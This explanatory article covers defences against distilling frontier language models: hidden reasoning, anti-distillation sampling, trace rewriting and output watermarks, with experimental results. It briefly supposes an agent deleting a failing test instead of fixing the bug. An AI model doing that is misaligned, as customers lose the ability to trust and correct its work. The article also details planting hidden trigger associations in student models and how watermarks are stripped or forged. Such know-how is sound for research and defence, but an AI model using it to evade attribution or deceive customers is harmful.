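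Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173. Trained on 5,000, the student model scored 67.0% on MATH-500, lower than before the training, but with 15,000 it scored 80.8%. Each answer from a frontier model would cost more, though probably not enough to deter a large company.

Preserved thinking, refusals and leak checks can't prevent trace inversion, because the copier asks ordinary questions and gets ordinary answers. Rewriting the visible reasoning doesn't help either, since the copier can ignore it and work from the answers. Hiding the trace still delays and weakens copying, more than it prevents it. OpenAI's experiment and the JEEBench results both suggest that a copier can do better with exact traces.

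### What customers lose

Preserved thinking can break programs that edit their own conversations, which many do for good reasons. For example, a coding agent might run a test that prints 20,000 lines. Once the agent has found the error, its software may cut the output to the few relevant lines so that the customer doesn't pay for the model to reread the rest with every request. Under the new rules, that cut invalidates all the reasoning that came after the output.

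Replacing old messages with a summary, inserting reminders and changing the available tools can cause the same problem. If the provider discards the reasoning, the model has to redo it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's developer documentation warns that this can increase costs, add delays and sometimes make answers worse. Anthropic recommends removing mismatched blocks only as a stopgap, because Claude may then write many more tokens.

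Both companies offer replacements. OpenAI has a feature that shortens a conversation while preserving the later reasoning, and it advises developers to add to the history instead of rewriting it. Anthropic offers test versions of a similar feature and of one that lets developers change tools partway through a conversation. It points out that leaving earlier messages unchanged also makes responses cheaper and faster, because the API can reuse work it has already done. But developers who rely on these features may find it harder to switch providers later.

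In October, Anthropic acknowledged that it had asked some developers to redesign their programs, and listed charging for blocked requests as another drawback. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gave no figure for mistaken blocks in its November post, so its extraction results measure how well the defences stop attackers but not how often they block reasonable requests for an explanation.

Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check a model's work. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might decide to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. A customer reading the full trace might see this plan before the agent carries it out, while a summary might mention only that the agent is dealing with a failing test. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions, ideally before it does something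 destructive.

A trace isn't a complete safeguard, as O'Shei accepts, because models don't always write down what led to their decisions. Customers can also inspect the files an agent changed and the commands it ran, but this often shows a mistake only after the agent has made it. The provider can still read the full trace for signs of trouble, but it doesn't know each customer's business well enough to recognise every harmful step.

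Outside researchers have a similar difficulty checking whether summaries are accurate. Since 20 November, OpenAI's usage policies have explicitly banned attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't train models. A researcher who extracted a trace to compare it with its summary would therefore seem to break them.

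## Altering outputs so that they train a student badly

Hiding a model's reasoning still leaves its answers available to copiers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce anti-distillation outputs, which are texts altered so that they serve customers well but train a student model badly.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the aim as two conditions:

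accuracy of a student trained on the original outputs − accuracy of one trained on the altered outputs > δ

accuracy of the original teacher − accuracy of the altered teacher ≤ ε

The provider wants a large δ and a small ε. With δ = 20 points and ε = 1 point, for example, the defence must reduce accuracy by more than 20 points for the copier and by at most one point for customers. Other researchers define the first condition by the student's loss, which should be high on a chosen task after training on the altered text. To meet both conditions, the provider has to find something that matters for training but not for readers.

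### Right answers with misleading probabilities

The idea comes from image classifiers. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced "nasty teachers", which classify images about as accurately as normal networks but are meant to be useless for distillation. Shown the BMW from Hinton and colleagues' example, a nasty teacher still answers "BMW", but its small probabilities for garbage truck, carrot and the other classes are misleading. Its training loss is

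*L* = cross-entropy on the correct labels − *ω* · KL(nasty teacher ‖ normal network),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and *ω* sets the balance. The first term keeps the top answer right, and the second pushes the remaining probabilities away from those of a normal network.

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) soon got around the defence in *Distilling the Undistillable*, increasing what students learned from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. The defence also offers little protection against a copier who sees only text, because the misleading information is in the probabilities.

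### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning traces. The method shifts the teacher's sampling towards tokens that would harm the performance of a student trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student the copier will use, so it estimates the harm on its own model, the proxy student, with weights *θ*ₚ.

The provider first chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics. It measures the proxy's loss ℓ on worked solutions and computes the gradient *g* = ∇ℓ(*θ*ₚ), the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. It does this once, before serving any customers.

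Next, it needs to know how training on a candidate token *x* would affect that loss. One small training step of size *η* would move the proxy's weights by *η*∇log *p*(*x*), which changes the loss by about

*η* · ⟨*g*, ∇log *p*(*x*)⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. A positive value means that learning this token would make the proxy worse at mathematics. But computing the inner product directly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in every response.

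Savani and colleagues avoid this by using the symmetry of the inner product, which also gives the rate at which log *p*(*x*) changes when the weights move along *g*. The provider therefore keeps two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly along *g* and one moved slightly the other way, and computes

Δ(*x*) = [log *p*(*x*; *θ*ₚ + *εg*) − log *p*(*x*; *θ*ₚ − *εg*)] / 2*ε*,

where *ε* is now the size of that move, 0.01 in the experiments. The first copy is a little worse at mathematics than the original proxy and the second a little better. A token scores high if the worse copy finds it more likely than the better copy does. One pass through each copy scores the entire vocabulary.

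Finally, the teacher draws its next token with probability

*P*(*x*) = (1/*Z*) · exp(log *p*(*x*; teacher) / *τ* + *λ*Δ(*x*)).

Here *τ* is the temperature, *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Setting *λ* = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the teacher is partway through the remainder trace and could continue with "so", "and" or "which", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If *τ* is 1 and *λ*Δ is −0.5, 1 and 0 respectively, the new probabilities are about 0.28, 0.64 and 0.08. The teacher now usually writes "and", a change a reader would hardly notice. At the final digit, the teacher gives "1" a probability of 0.97 and "2" only 0.01. The method therefore tends to leave such high-probability answers unchanged, because *λ*Δ would have to be about 4.6 higher for "2" than for "1" to make the two equally likely.

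### What antidistillation sampling costs

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model of similar size as the student. Without the defence, the teacher scored 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and a student distilled from it scored 52%. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4 points, the student's fell to 40%. Raising the teacher's temperature until it lost the same 4 points left the student at about 52%, so added randomness alone doesn't explain the student's drop under the defence.

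In another test, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. The test was probably GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which Ma and colleagues measured the same teacher's accuracy at 88.8%. Savani and colleagues also report a drop in student accuracy on the harder competition problems in MATH, with relatively little loss of accuracy for the teacher.

A student at 56% has still gained from distillation. When the defence was strong enough to leave the student worse than before distillation, the teacher's accuracy fell to about 70%, a loss few customers would accept. The defence was also easy to see in the traces at that strength. In one published example, the trace for a question about a painter's sales begins with stray words, several repetitions of "fiber" and a statement that the model's job is to provide XML-RPC requests (messages between programs),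 before reaching the correct solution. Even at a milder setting, with the teacher at 82%, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet ends by calling her "Stingy Betty".

Accuracy scores don't detect this kind of damage, because the final answer may still be right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls it "anti-distillation hacking" and presents a method that produces cleaner traces.

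The method also needs two passes through the proxy for every token the teacher writes. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this doubles the computation. A proxy a hundredth of the teacher's size would add about 2%, but might be worse at predicting how a copier's much larger student learns. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, one of the method's developers, said it was "not a practical approach yet by any means".

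During training, the student's loss on the altered traces fell as usual while its loss on other problems rose. A copier who watched only the training loss would miss the damage, but any serious lab also tests its models on separate problems. Javaheri and colleagues have since tested whether the damage survives reinforcement learning.

### Retraining the teacher's last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, avoid the extra work per token by changing the teacher in advance. They retrain only its output layer. The loss for each token is

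*L* = cross-entropy − *λ* · *m* · KL(teacher ‖ proxy),

where *m* is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer. The first term keeps the teacher accurate, while the second pushes its reasoning away from what the proxy would predict. The retraining took only 100 steps, and the new layer adds nothing to the cost of serving the model.

Li and colleagues retrained the same 7-billion-weight teacher that Savani and colleagues used. Its accuracy rose by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, and fell by 2.4 on a set of science questions. A small Llama student lost 12.9 points on GSM8K and 20.8 on MATH. A small Gemma student lost 39 points on common-sense questions, although the teacher's retraining used only mathematics.

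These losses are relative to the same students before distillation, so they don't measure how much the students would have gained from the unaltered teacher. Small models can also get worse when they train on unaltered text, as Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student did on GPT-5 mini's answers, so the defence may not have caused the whole loss.

The strength *λ* is hard to set. At a third of the chosen value, the protection was modest. At about three times the chosen value, the performance of both the teacher and the student fell to nearly zero.

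A typical altered trace stays coherent but contains more doubts and unnecessary checks, which may add tokens that customers pay for. Li and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge 30 traces from each of four tests, and it labelled between 19% and 31% unnatural. They give no figure for the original teacher's traces, so it isn't clear how much of this the alteration caused.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) uses a single training setting to make teacher models easier or harder to distil. Two open models made "undistillable" this way kept roughly their original scores. A company could in principle use the easier version to train its own small models and release the harder one.

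### Rewriting the trace after the teacher has finished

A provider can also leave the teacher unchanged and have a second model edit its reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PART, which makes two changes that should matter little to a human reader.

The first change removes expressions such as "Hmm" and "Wait". They carry little information, but a student finds them hard to predict, so they have a large effect on its training. For a token *y*, the squared size of the gradient with respect to the logits is

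Σᵢ *p*ᵢ² + 1 − 2*p*ᵧ,

where *p*ᵢ is the student's probability for each token. If there are only two possible tokens and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.97, this is about 0.002. If it gives it 0.2, the value is 1.28, roughly 700 times as large.

The second change puts each intermediate conclusion before the working that supports it. In the rewritten remainder trace, the repeating cycle of remainders (2, 4, 3, 1) would come before the calculations that produce it. A human reader can follow this just as well, since textbooks often state a result before proving it. But a student model trained on such traces learns to write down the cycle before working it out, so it has to guess on a new question.

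Ding and colleagues trained Qwen students on about 17,000 traces, either original or rewritten. The table gives the students' average scores on four tests of mathematics, programming and science, along with their scores on AIME 2024, all in per cent.

| Student | Average, original traces | Average, rewritten traces | AIME, original traces | AIME, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
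| 7B | 49.9 | 42.3 | 32.7 | 22.1 |
| 14B | 60.8 | 49.8 | 43.8 | 25.8 |
| 32B | 69.8 | 63.6 | 54.2 | 46.9 |

The 32B student kept about 91% of its average score, so PART weakens distillation without stopping it. More data didn't make up for the rewriting. The 7B student averaged 43.6% after training on about 114,000 rewritten traces from another collection, less than it had reached with 17,000 original traces.

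PART leaves the final answer unchanged and adds about 4% to the computation used by a model like DeepSeek's R1. In a survey of 31 people, most found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. But a provider that now shows only summaries would give copiers more of the model's reasoning if it switched to PART. Ding and colleagues did not compare students trained on PART's traces with students trained on summaries.

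Ma and colleagues' rewriting does much more damage. They ask a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite each trace so that it keeps its meaning and correct answer but trains a student poorly. Another model proposes several versions of the rewriting instruction, the researchers train proxy students on the resulting traces, and the model uses the students' scores to propose improved versions. They also use rewriting to insert watermarks.

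With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61% lower than students trained on the original traces. Scores fell more for more capable students, perhaps because they learned the faulty reasoning better.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, but only because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion weights and the rewriter about 120 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, and a weaker one might introduce errors. Using the best model to both write and rewrite each trace could roughly double the cost.

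*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make such changes harder to notice by altering only a few influential parts of each trace.

### Removing information from token probabilities

Fang and colleagues deal with copiers who can see the teacher's logits. Suppose the right next token is "1" for both the remainder question and a question about how many moons the Earth has. The logits for the two questions will still differ, because the other plausible tokens are different. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities learns from these differences.

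Fang and colleagues measure this extra information with the conditional mutual information

*I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*),

where *X* is the input, *Y* the correct next token and *Z* the teacher's logits. It is the amount that *Z* reveals about *X* to someone who already knows *Y*. If *Z* contained nothing but the correct token, the value would be zero.

The provider multiplies the logits by a matrix *M* before returning them. Processing the logits in this way can't add information about the input, so

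*I*(*X*; *MZ* | *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*).

This alone doesn't guarantee a useful reduction, since a matrix that left the logits unchanged would also satisfy it. Fang and colleagues therefore train *M* to keep the correct token likely and to turn the gradient that a proxy student receives as far as possible from the original one. They report that, in tests on Llama 3 and other models, this significantly weakened four distillation methods that match probabilities while preserving task accuracy.

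Even if altering the probabilities worked perfectly, copiers could still fine-tune on the text. The method is most useful to a provider that wants to keep returning probabilities to customers, such as the company that uses them to find invoices the model is unsure about. But those customers need to check whether the altered probabilities still reflect the model's uncertainty.

### Giving accounts the same randomness

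*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* leaves the teacher's probabilities alone and changes the random numbers used to choose tokens. A model's response can be written as

*x* = *G*(*q*, *ε*),

where *q* is the question, *ε* the random numbers and *G* a fixed procedure. Normally, each request gets fresh random numbers. Under this defence, they depend on the subject of the question and on how many times the account has already asked about that subject, combined with the provider's secret key.

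A copier might send the remainder question from 50 new accounts to get 50 different traces. But each account is asking about the subject for the first time, so all 50 get the same random numbers and the same trace. Similar but not identical questions get different responses, but those responses still share random numbers, so together they teach the student less than independent responses would.

"Lossless" here means that each response to an account follows the teacher's original probabilities for that question, and that repeated responses to the same account are independent of one another. Someone with a single account therefore can't distinguish the defended service from the original using only their own responses. The definition doesn't cover comparisons between accounts. If ten colleagues each ask for a product name in the same words from new accounts, they will all get the same suggestion.

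In a simplified version of the theory, there are no questions and each of *K* accounts collects *T* samples. The bound on the gap between the student's training loss and its loss on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). With shared random numbers, it shrinks only as 1/√*T*, because the other accounts add no new samples. With 50 accounts, sharing makes the bound about seven times as large.

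The researchers used a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights and three students with 7 or 8 billion each. This teacher is much closer to a commercial model than the teachers in the other experiments. They report that the defence substantially lowered the students' accuracy in mathematics and programming, and they found a similar effect with image generators.

A copier can avoid the problem by sending all its questions on one subject from the same account, but rate limits then become more effective. Moonshot's relay, for example, would have had to send its questions through far fewer accounts, each of them busier. The defence doesn't work against a copier who needs only 1,000 traces and can collect them from one account.

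### How the methods compare

| Method | What the provider needs | Effect on the teacher | Effect on the student | Proxy and tested student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling (Savani and colleagues) | Token probabilities during writing | 4 points lower on MMLU; about double the computing | 52% to 40% on MMLU | Different model families |
| DOGe (Li and colleagues) | Weights of the output layer | From 2.4 points lower to 1.5 higher | 9 to 39 points below its level before distillation | Always different models, some from other families |
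| PART (Ding and colleagues) | Finished trace | Answer unchanged; about 4% more computing | Average 6 to 12 points lower | No proxy |
| Trace rewriting (Ma and colleagues) | Finished trace and a strong second model | Higher accuracy, thanks to the second model | Below 20% on GSM8K and MATH | Proxies used to choose the best instruction |
| Mutual information (Fang and colleagues) | Logits | Accuracy preserved | Learns less from probabilities | Proxy used to train the matrix |
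| Shared randomness (*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*) | Control of random numbers across accounts | Same probabilities for each account | Lower accuracy in mathematics and programming | No proxy |

The table can't show which method protects best, because the researchers used different students, tests and baselines. Most of the students were also small. Li and colleagues give a theorem that their defence harms students in general, but it assumes that text which is hard for the proxies to learn from is also hard for other students. Their experiments support this for models of about a billion weights, but a Chinese lab's student may be hundreds of times larger and already good at reasoning.

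Most of these methods also need a visible reasoning trace to alter. The leading US providers now hide theirs, so they can alter only the explanation in the answer, the summary of the reasoning, and the model's code and tool calls. A provider can reorder an explanation fairly safely, but an unusual token may break a program. Copiers currently want coding and tool use most, and customers can least tolerate changes to those outputs.

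### Altering responses in secret

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US AI companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that copiers gain less from them. This is one of three actions the agencies want companies to take immediately. The word "subtly" implies that the provider wouldn't tell the customer, since a copier who knew which responses had changed could discard them.

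Altering only suspicious traffic would spare most customers the loss of quality and save the provider computing costs. DOGe suits this approach because a provider can keep two output layers and switch between them. But the agencies also say that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copier could send the same questions from a heavily used account and a new one, then compare the answers. If the alterations were noticeable, the copier would also learn which accounts the provider suspected.

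Outsiders can't easily find out how common it is for companies to alter outputs so that they train a student badly. The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI described in October and November mostly block requests, hide reasoning or close accounts, all of which a customer can notice. A company that altered responses would have good reason not to announce it.

### The cost to people who are wrongly suspected

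Secretly altering outputs makes detection errors harder to discover and correct. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, the detector wrongly flagged 9,990 honest users. If each of them asked 100 questions a week and the defence lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, they would together get about 40,000 extra wrong answers a week. A user banned by mistake knows about it and can appeal, even if the reply takes weeks. Someone who gets worse answers may blame the model or their own prompts, and may act on a wrong answer.

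Altered outputs could also harm customers who are allowed to train on them. For example, a company might use an authorised tool to distil a small model that sorts invoices. If the provider mistakes the company for someone copying its model without permission and alters the responses the company receives, the small model will perform badly, and the company's engineers may spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own code.

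Some alterations are more deceptive than others. PART rearranges true statements, and shared randomness gives each customer an ordinary response, but a trace with false or misleading steps could harm customers who rely on it to learn a method or check an agent's plan. An older defence for classifiers was even more deceptive. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2020 that a classifier return incorrect predictions for inputs unlike its normal ones, so an honest customer with an unusual case would get a deliberately wrong answer.

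A provider could state in its terms that it may alter responses to accounts it suspects of distillation. This would warn honest customers without telling copiers which accounts it had flagged. The provider could also alter only the reasoning and guarantee that final answers stay the same, though this would protect less of what copiers want.

Sabotage can also harm people who use the student model. If a copier releases a model without noticing the damage, its users, who had no part in the copying, may get unreliable code or medical advice. Bans and refusals reduce the copier's data without teaching the student anything false.

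### An exemption for safety researchers

Safety researchers are especially likely to look like copiers because they send thousands of similar prompts, ask models to explain their reasoning and save the results. If a provider altered its responses to them, they would be testing a different model from the one other customers use. They might report a fault the defence introduced, or miss a real one that the altered reasoning hid.

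One solution is to guarantee approved researchers unaltered outputs. But copiers would also seek approval, as they did with Anthropic's security research programmes, and independent researchers might struggle to qualify.

With an exemption, the provider also knows who is testing its model. Some researchers prefer to use ordinary accounts, so that the provider can't give them a better-behaved model than the public gets. For them, a promise not to secretly alter anyone's answers would be more useful than an exemption. Without such a promise, an independent auditor could compare the answers that flagged and ordinary accounts get to the same questions, and publish how much they differ without naming the accounts.

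## Watermarks that show a model was trained on another's outputs

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider places in its model's text and can later find with a secret key. It doesn't stop copying but, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* notes, it gives the provider a way to attribute the copying afterwards and perhaps to go to court. Because the pattern stays in the text when the text is resold, a lab that bought Claude transcripts from a reseller and never opened its own account could still end up with a student model that carries the watermark.

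### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before the model picks each token, the provider's software uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples as usual.

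Suppose the model's next word could be "so", "and" or "which", with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and only "and" is green. With δ = 2, the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. If the previous word were different, "so" might be green instead, which keeps the watermark from always favouring the same words.

The mark has little effect where the model is almost certain of the next token, but it can change the output where the model is only fairly certain. If "1" has a probability of 0.97 and is red, while "2" has a probability of 0.01 and is the only green alternative, the mark raises the chance of writing "2" to about 7%. A strong mark can therefore cause mistakes in mathematics.

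To test a text, the provider regenerates the lists from the key and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need to run the model. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

For example, with 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens. If the provider finds 130, *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in 100,000.

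With a threshold of *z* = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. In most of the passages they missed, the model had little choice of words, as when it nearly copied text it had memorised.

### Why a student inherits the pattern

Fine-tuning trains a student to predict the teacher's tokens. If "and" follows a certain word unusually often in the watermarked text, the student learns to give "and" a higher probability after that word. It learns many small preferences like this, each tied to the tokens just before it, but not the key or the rule behind the lists. It therefore has no such preference after sequences that weren't in its training data.

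The inherited pattern is much weaker than the original, so the provider needs far more text to find it. Suppose a student picks green tokens 52% of the time instead of 50%. Then *z* would be only about 0.6 in 200 tokens, but 4 in 10,000 tokens and 8 in 40,000.

Gu and colleagues showed in 2023 that training can build a watermark into a model's weights, so that the model writes marked text without special sampling software. A copier's student model usually learns the pattern less completely, because only part of its training data is marked. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) derives separate tests for full and partial inheritance of a watermark.

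### Testing a student for the mark

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much watermarked text a student model must be trained on before a provider can detect that training. The teacher, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, generated 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The researchers fine-tuned an older Llama model on six versions of this dataset, in which between 0% and 100% of the text carried a green-list watermark.

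The study compared two kinds of access to the student model. A provider that can download the student's weights can feed it watermarked text and record which token it predicts at each position. A provider limited to an API has to send prompts and examine the answers, which took roughly 10,000 requests. The study also varied whether the provider had kept the exact text the copier received.

The table shows the p-values, which give the chance that a student with no marked training data would score at least as high.

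| What the provider knows | With the student's weights | Through an API only |
|---|---|---|
| The text it sent to the copier | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data |
| Only the general kind of text | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data | Below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked data |

Account records therefore make a watermark much more useful. Anthropic says it can link many exchanges to particular labs, and several of those labs publish the weights of some of their models. This would put Anthropic in the most favourable position in the table. If a lab bought its transcripts from someone else, the provider wouldn't know which text to look for.

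The test can falsely flag a student if it counts repeated text. When Sander and colleagues first tested students through an API, even those that had seen no marked data got p-values below 10⁻³⁰, because the prompts contained marked text that the students could repeat in their answers. The researchers corrected this by ignoring sequences that appeared in the prompt and counting every other sequence only once. The average p-value for unexposed students then rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

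The watermark is also easier to detect in a student when fewer preceding tokens determine each green list. In a test where all the training text was marked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows them. A watermark that works well on text may therefore be barely detectable in a student trained on that text.

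The copier is unlikely to notice the watermark from the student model's performance. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, student models averaged 15.7% on a set of standard tests after training on fully marked data and 15.8% after training on unmarked data. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning traces. Students trained on unmarked traces scored 78.8% on GSM8K, as did those trained on traces marked with SynthID, Google's watermark. Students trained on traces with two other watermarks scored 77.7% and 81.0%.

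### Signatures designed for distillation

An ordinary green-list watermark boosts every green token equally, including ones a student would hardly ever write. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead boost the green tokens that a student is most likely to pick up. They estimate these with a proxy student, as in antidistillation sampling. If the proxy gives token *t* a probability *q*ₜ, and the green tokens have a total probability *L*, the adjustment is in proportion to

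Δ(*t*) = *q*ₜ · (1 − *L*) for a green token, and −*q*ₜ · *L* for a red one.

Suppose the proxy gives "so", "and" and "which" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the last two are green. *L* is then 0.40, and the adjustments are −0.24, 0.18 and 0.06. "And" gets three times the boost of "which", because the student is more likely to use it.

The researchers trained 100 students on marked mathematics traces and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic test, they used a student from a different model family than the proxy, saw only its text and did not know its exact training data. With the threshold set so that no unmarked student was flagged, they detected 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the ordinary green-list method. Because they tested only 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

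The mark reduced the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 67%, compared with the 88.8% that Ma and colleagues measured for the same teacher without a mark. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the responses sent to suspected copiers. But the copier's training data would then mix marked and unmarked text, and detection became weaker as the share of marked text fell.

Ma and colleagues use trace rewriting, which can also damage a student model, to plant a specific association in the student. A second model works a short statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. The provider later gives the suspected student prompts containing the trigger and checks whether it produces the target. An invented example is "veltrane = 41", which a model is unlikely to have learned anywhere else.

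They compared this with more than three other kinds of watermark. For each test, the table shows the percentage of trials that flagged a marked student, then the percentage that flagged an unmarked one, when the provider could ask 20 questions.

| Method | Teacher's accuracy | Llama 8B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
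| Green list | 71.2% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 88 / 0 |
| Inserting a message directly | 88.8% | 100 / 2 | 52 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Trace rewriting | 91.0% | 100 / 2 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The synonym test is useless as evidence because it flags nearly every model. The green-list result looks worse than Sander and colleagues' findings, but they scored hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than 20 answers contain. Detecting a planted association takes much less text, and one question was nearly always enough for the 8B student.

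The false positive rates come from 100 random selections of prompts, so they don't measure how the test would perform on 100 independently trained models. The method also puts a meaningless statement into some of the reasoning that honest customers read, and it requires the provider to show that reasoning.

A teacher model can leave a mark on a student model even if the copier uses the teacher only to grade the student's work. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students learned a recognisable form of answer and way of solving problems from the teacher's numerical scores alone.

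### How the mark weakens

A copier who wants to remove a watermark must also keep the student model useful. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes evading detection as a requirement on top of training a good student.

Paraphrasing the text before training is the obvious way to remove a watermark, since it replaces the word choices that carry the pattern. 新智元's *Anthropic给Claude装了隐形卧底！全球生效* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions a study in which a paraphrasing tool removed the watermark from 58 of 59 texts for four cents. The report gives few details, but Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) also acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark, while light editing probably doesn't.

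Paraphrasing made Ma and colleagues' planted association easier to detect, probably because the new wording kept the link between trigger and target. Paraphrasing also lowered the student's accuracy in mathematics. Deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign lowered accuracy even more, as expected when the deleted text includes the results of calculations, and the mark was still detectable. Ma and colleagues assumed that the copier didn't know the planted text. A copier who suspected this method could search the traces for odd statements that keep recurring.

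If the copier translates the outputs with another model, the effect is similar to paraphrasing. Even without translation, the provider needs to test the student in the language of the marked text. Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English text and got a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when they tested it in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages.

Using several teachers dilutes each provider's mark. If a copier takes equal amounts of data from ten teachers, each teacher's share is 10%, about the minimum that Sander and colleagues could detect through an API without knowing the training text. Adding the copier's own data would reduce each share further. But a provider could still detect a much smaller share if it had kept its exchanges with the copier or could download the student.

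Further training also weakens the mark. After fine-tuning a student on data that was 10% marked, Sander and colleagues trained it again on human-written conversations. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. They did not test a long run of reinforcement learning, which a serious copier would probably add. *Radioactive Feedback* reports that its mark also survived continued training, though training meant to remove the mark weakened it further.

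Distilling a watermarked model into a new one doesn't reliably remove the watermark either. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) considers a thief who steals a watermarked model's weights, trains a different kind of model on its outputs and publishes only the new model's text. The new model inherited the watermark and was 2.4% to 3.1% less accurate than the stolen one. However, the watermark test flagged slightly more than the intended 1% of text from models trained on the outputs of an unwatermarked version of the original. The researchers therefore recommend including such models when setting the test's threshold.

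### Forged and second-hand marks

Someone who collects enough watermarked text may be able to work out which tokens the watermark favours, then write new text with the same pattern. Jovanović and colleagues described this "watermark stealing" in 2024. A forger could publish the new text where a competitor gathers training data, and the competitor's model might then appear to have been trained on the provider's outputs.

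A student model can also pass on a watermark without anyone intending it. If one lab trains a model on Claude's outputs and a second lab trains on that model's outputs, the second lab's model may inherit some of Claude's pattern, even if the second lab never used Claude.

The public web is a more common source of confusion, because people post AI-written articles, answers and code, and developers collect those pages for pre-training. Sander and colleagues add that crowd workers sometimes use chatbots for their tasks, so a company may buy what it thinks is human writing and get watermarked text instead. DeepSeek has said that its base model's training data may have included AI-written text from the web, and it could give the same explanation if one of its models tested positive for a watermark.

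A provider could separate these cases by using a different key for suspected copiers. If a student model showed that key's pattern, training on ordinary web pages would be a much less likely explanation. The provider could also compare how the student reacts to exchanges sent to the suspected accounts and to similar text that was never released. A student trained on the exchanges should react more strongly to them. Neither method rules out that a reseller leaked the text or that the copier published it.

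### The watermark in Claude's text

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, using a version of SynthID-Text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains how the published method works. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the preceding tokens give every candidate a value of 0 or 1. A candidate with 1 beats one with 0, and ties are settled at random. The detector averages these values over a text, and the result is about one half without a watermark and higher with one.

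The watermark chooses among candidate tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, so it shouldn't introduce strange words. Google tested it on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. But the same key favours the same choices after the same tokens, and a student model trained on the output can learn that pattern. Anthropic hasn't published how many preceding tokens its version uses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pattern a student would learn.

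The watermark is weakest in some of the text that copiers want most, such as code. Code often has to be exact, so there is little room for a watermark outside comments and arbitrary names. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models, including Opus 4.6, may not carry the watermark reliably when a user changes certain sampling settings. A copier using one of those models could therefore weaken the watermark by changing those settings in each request.

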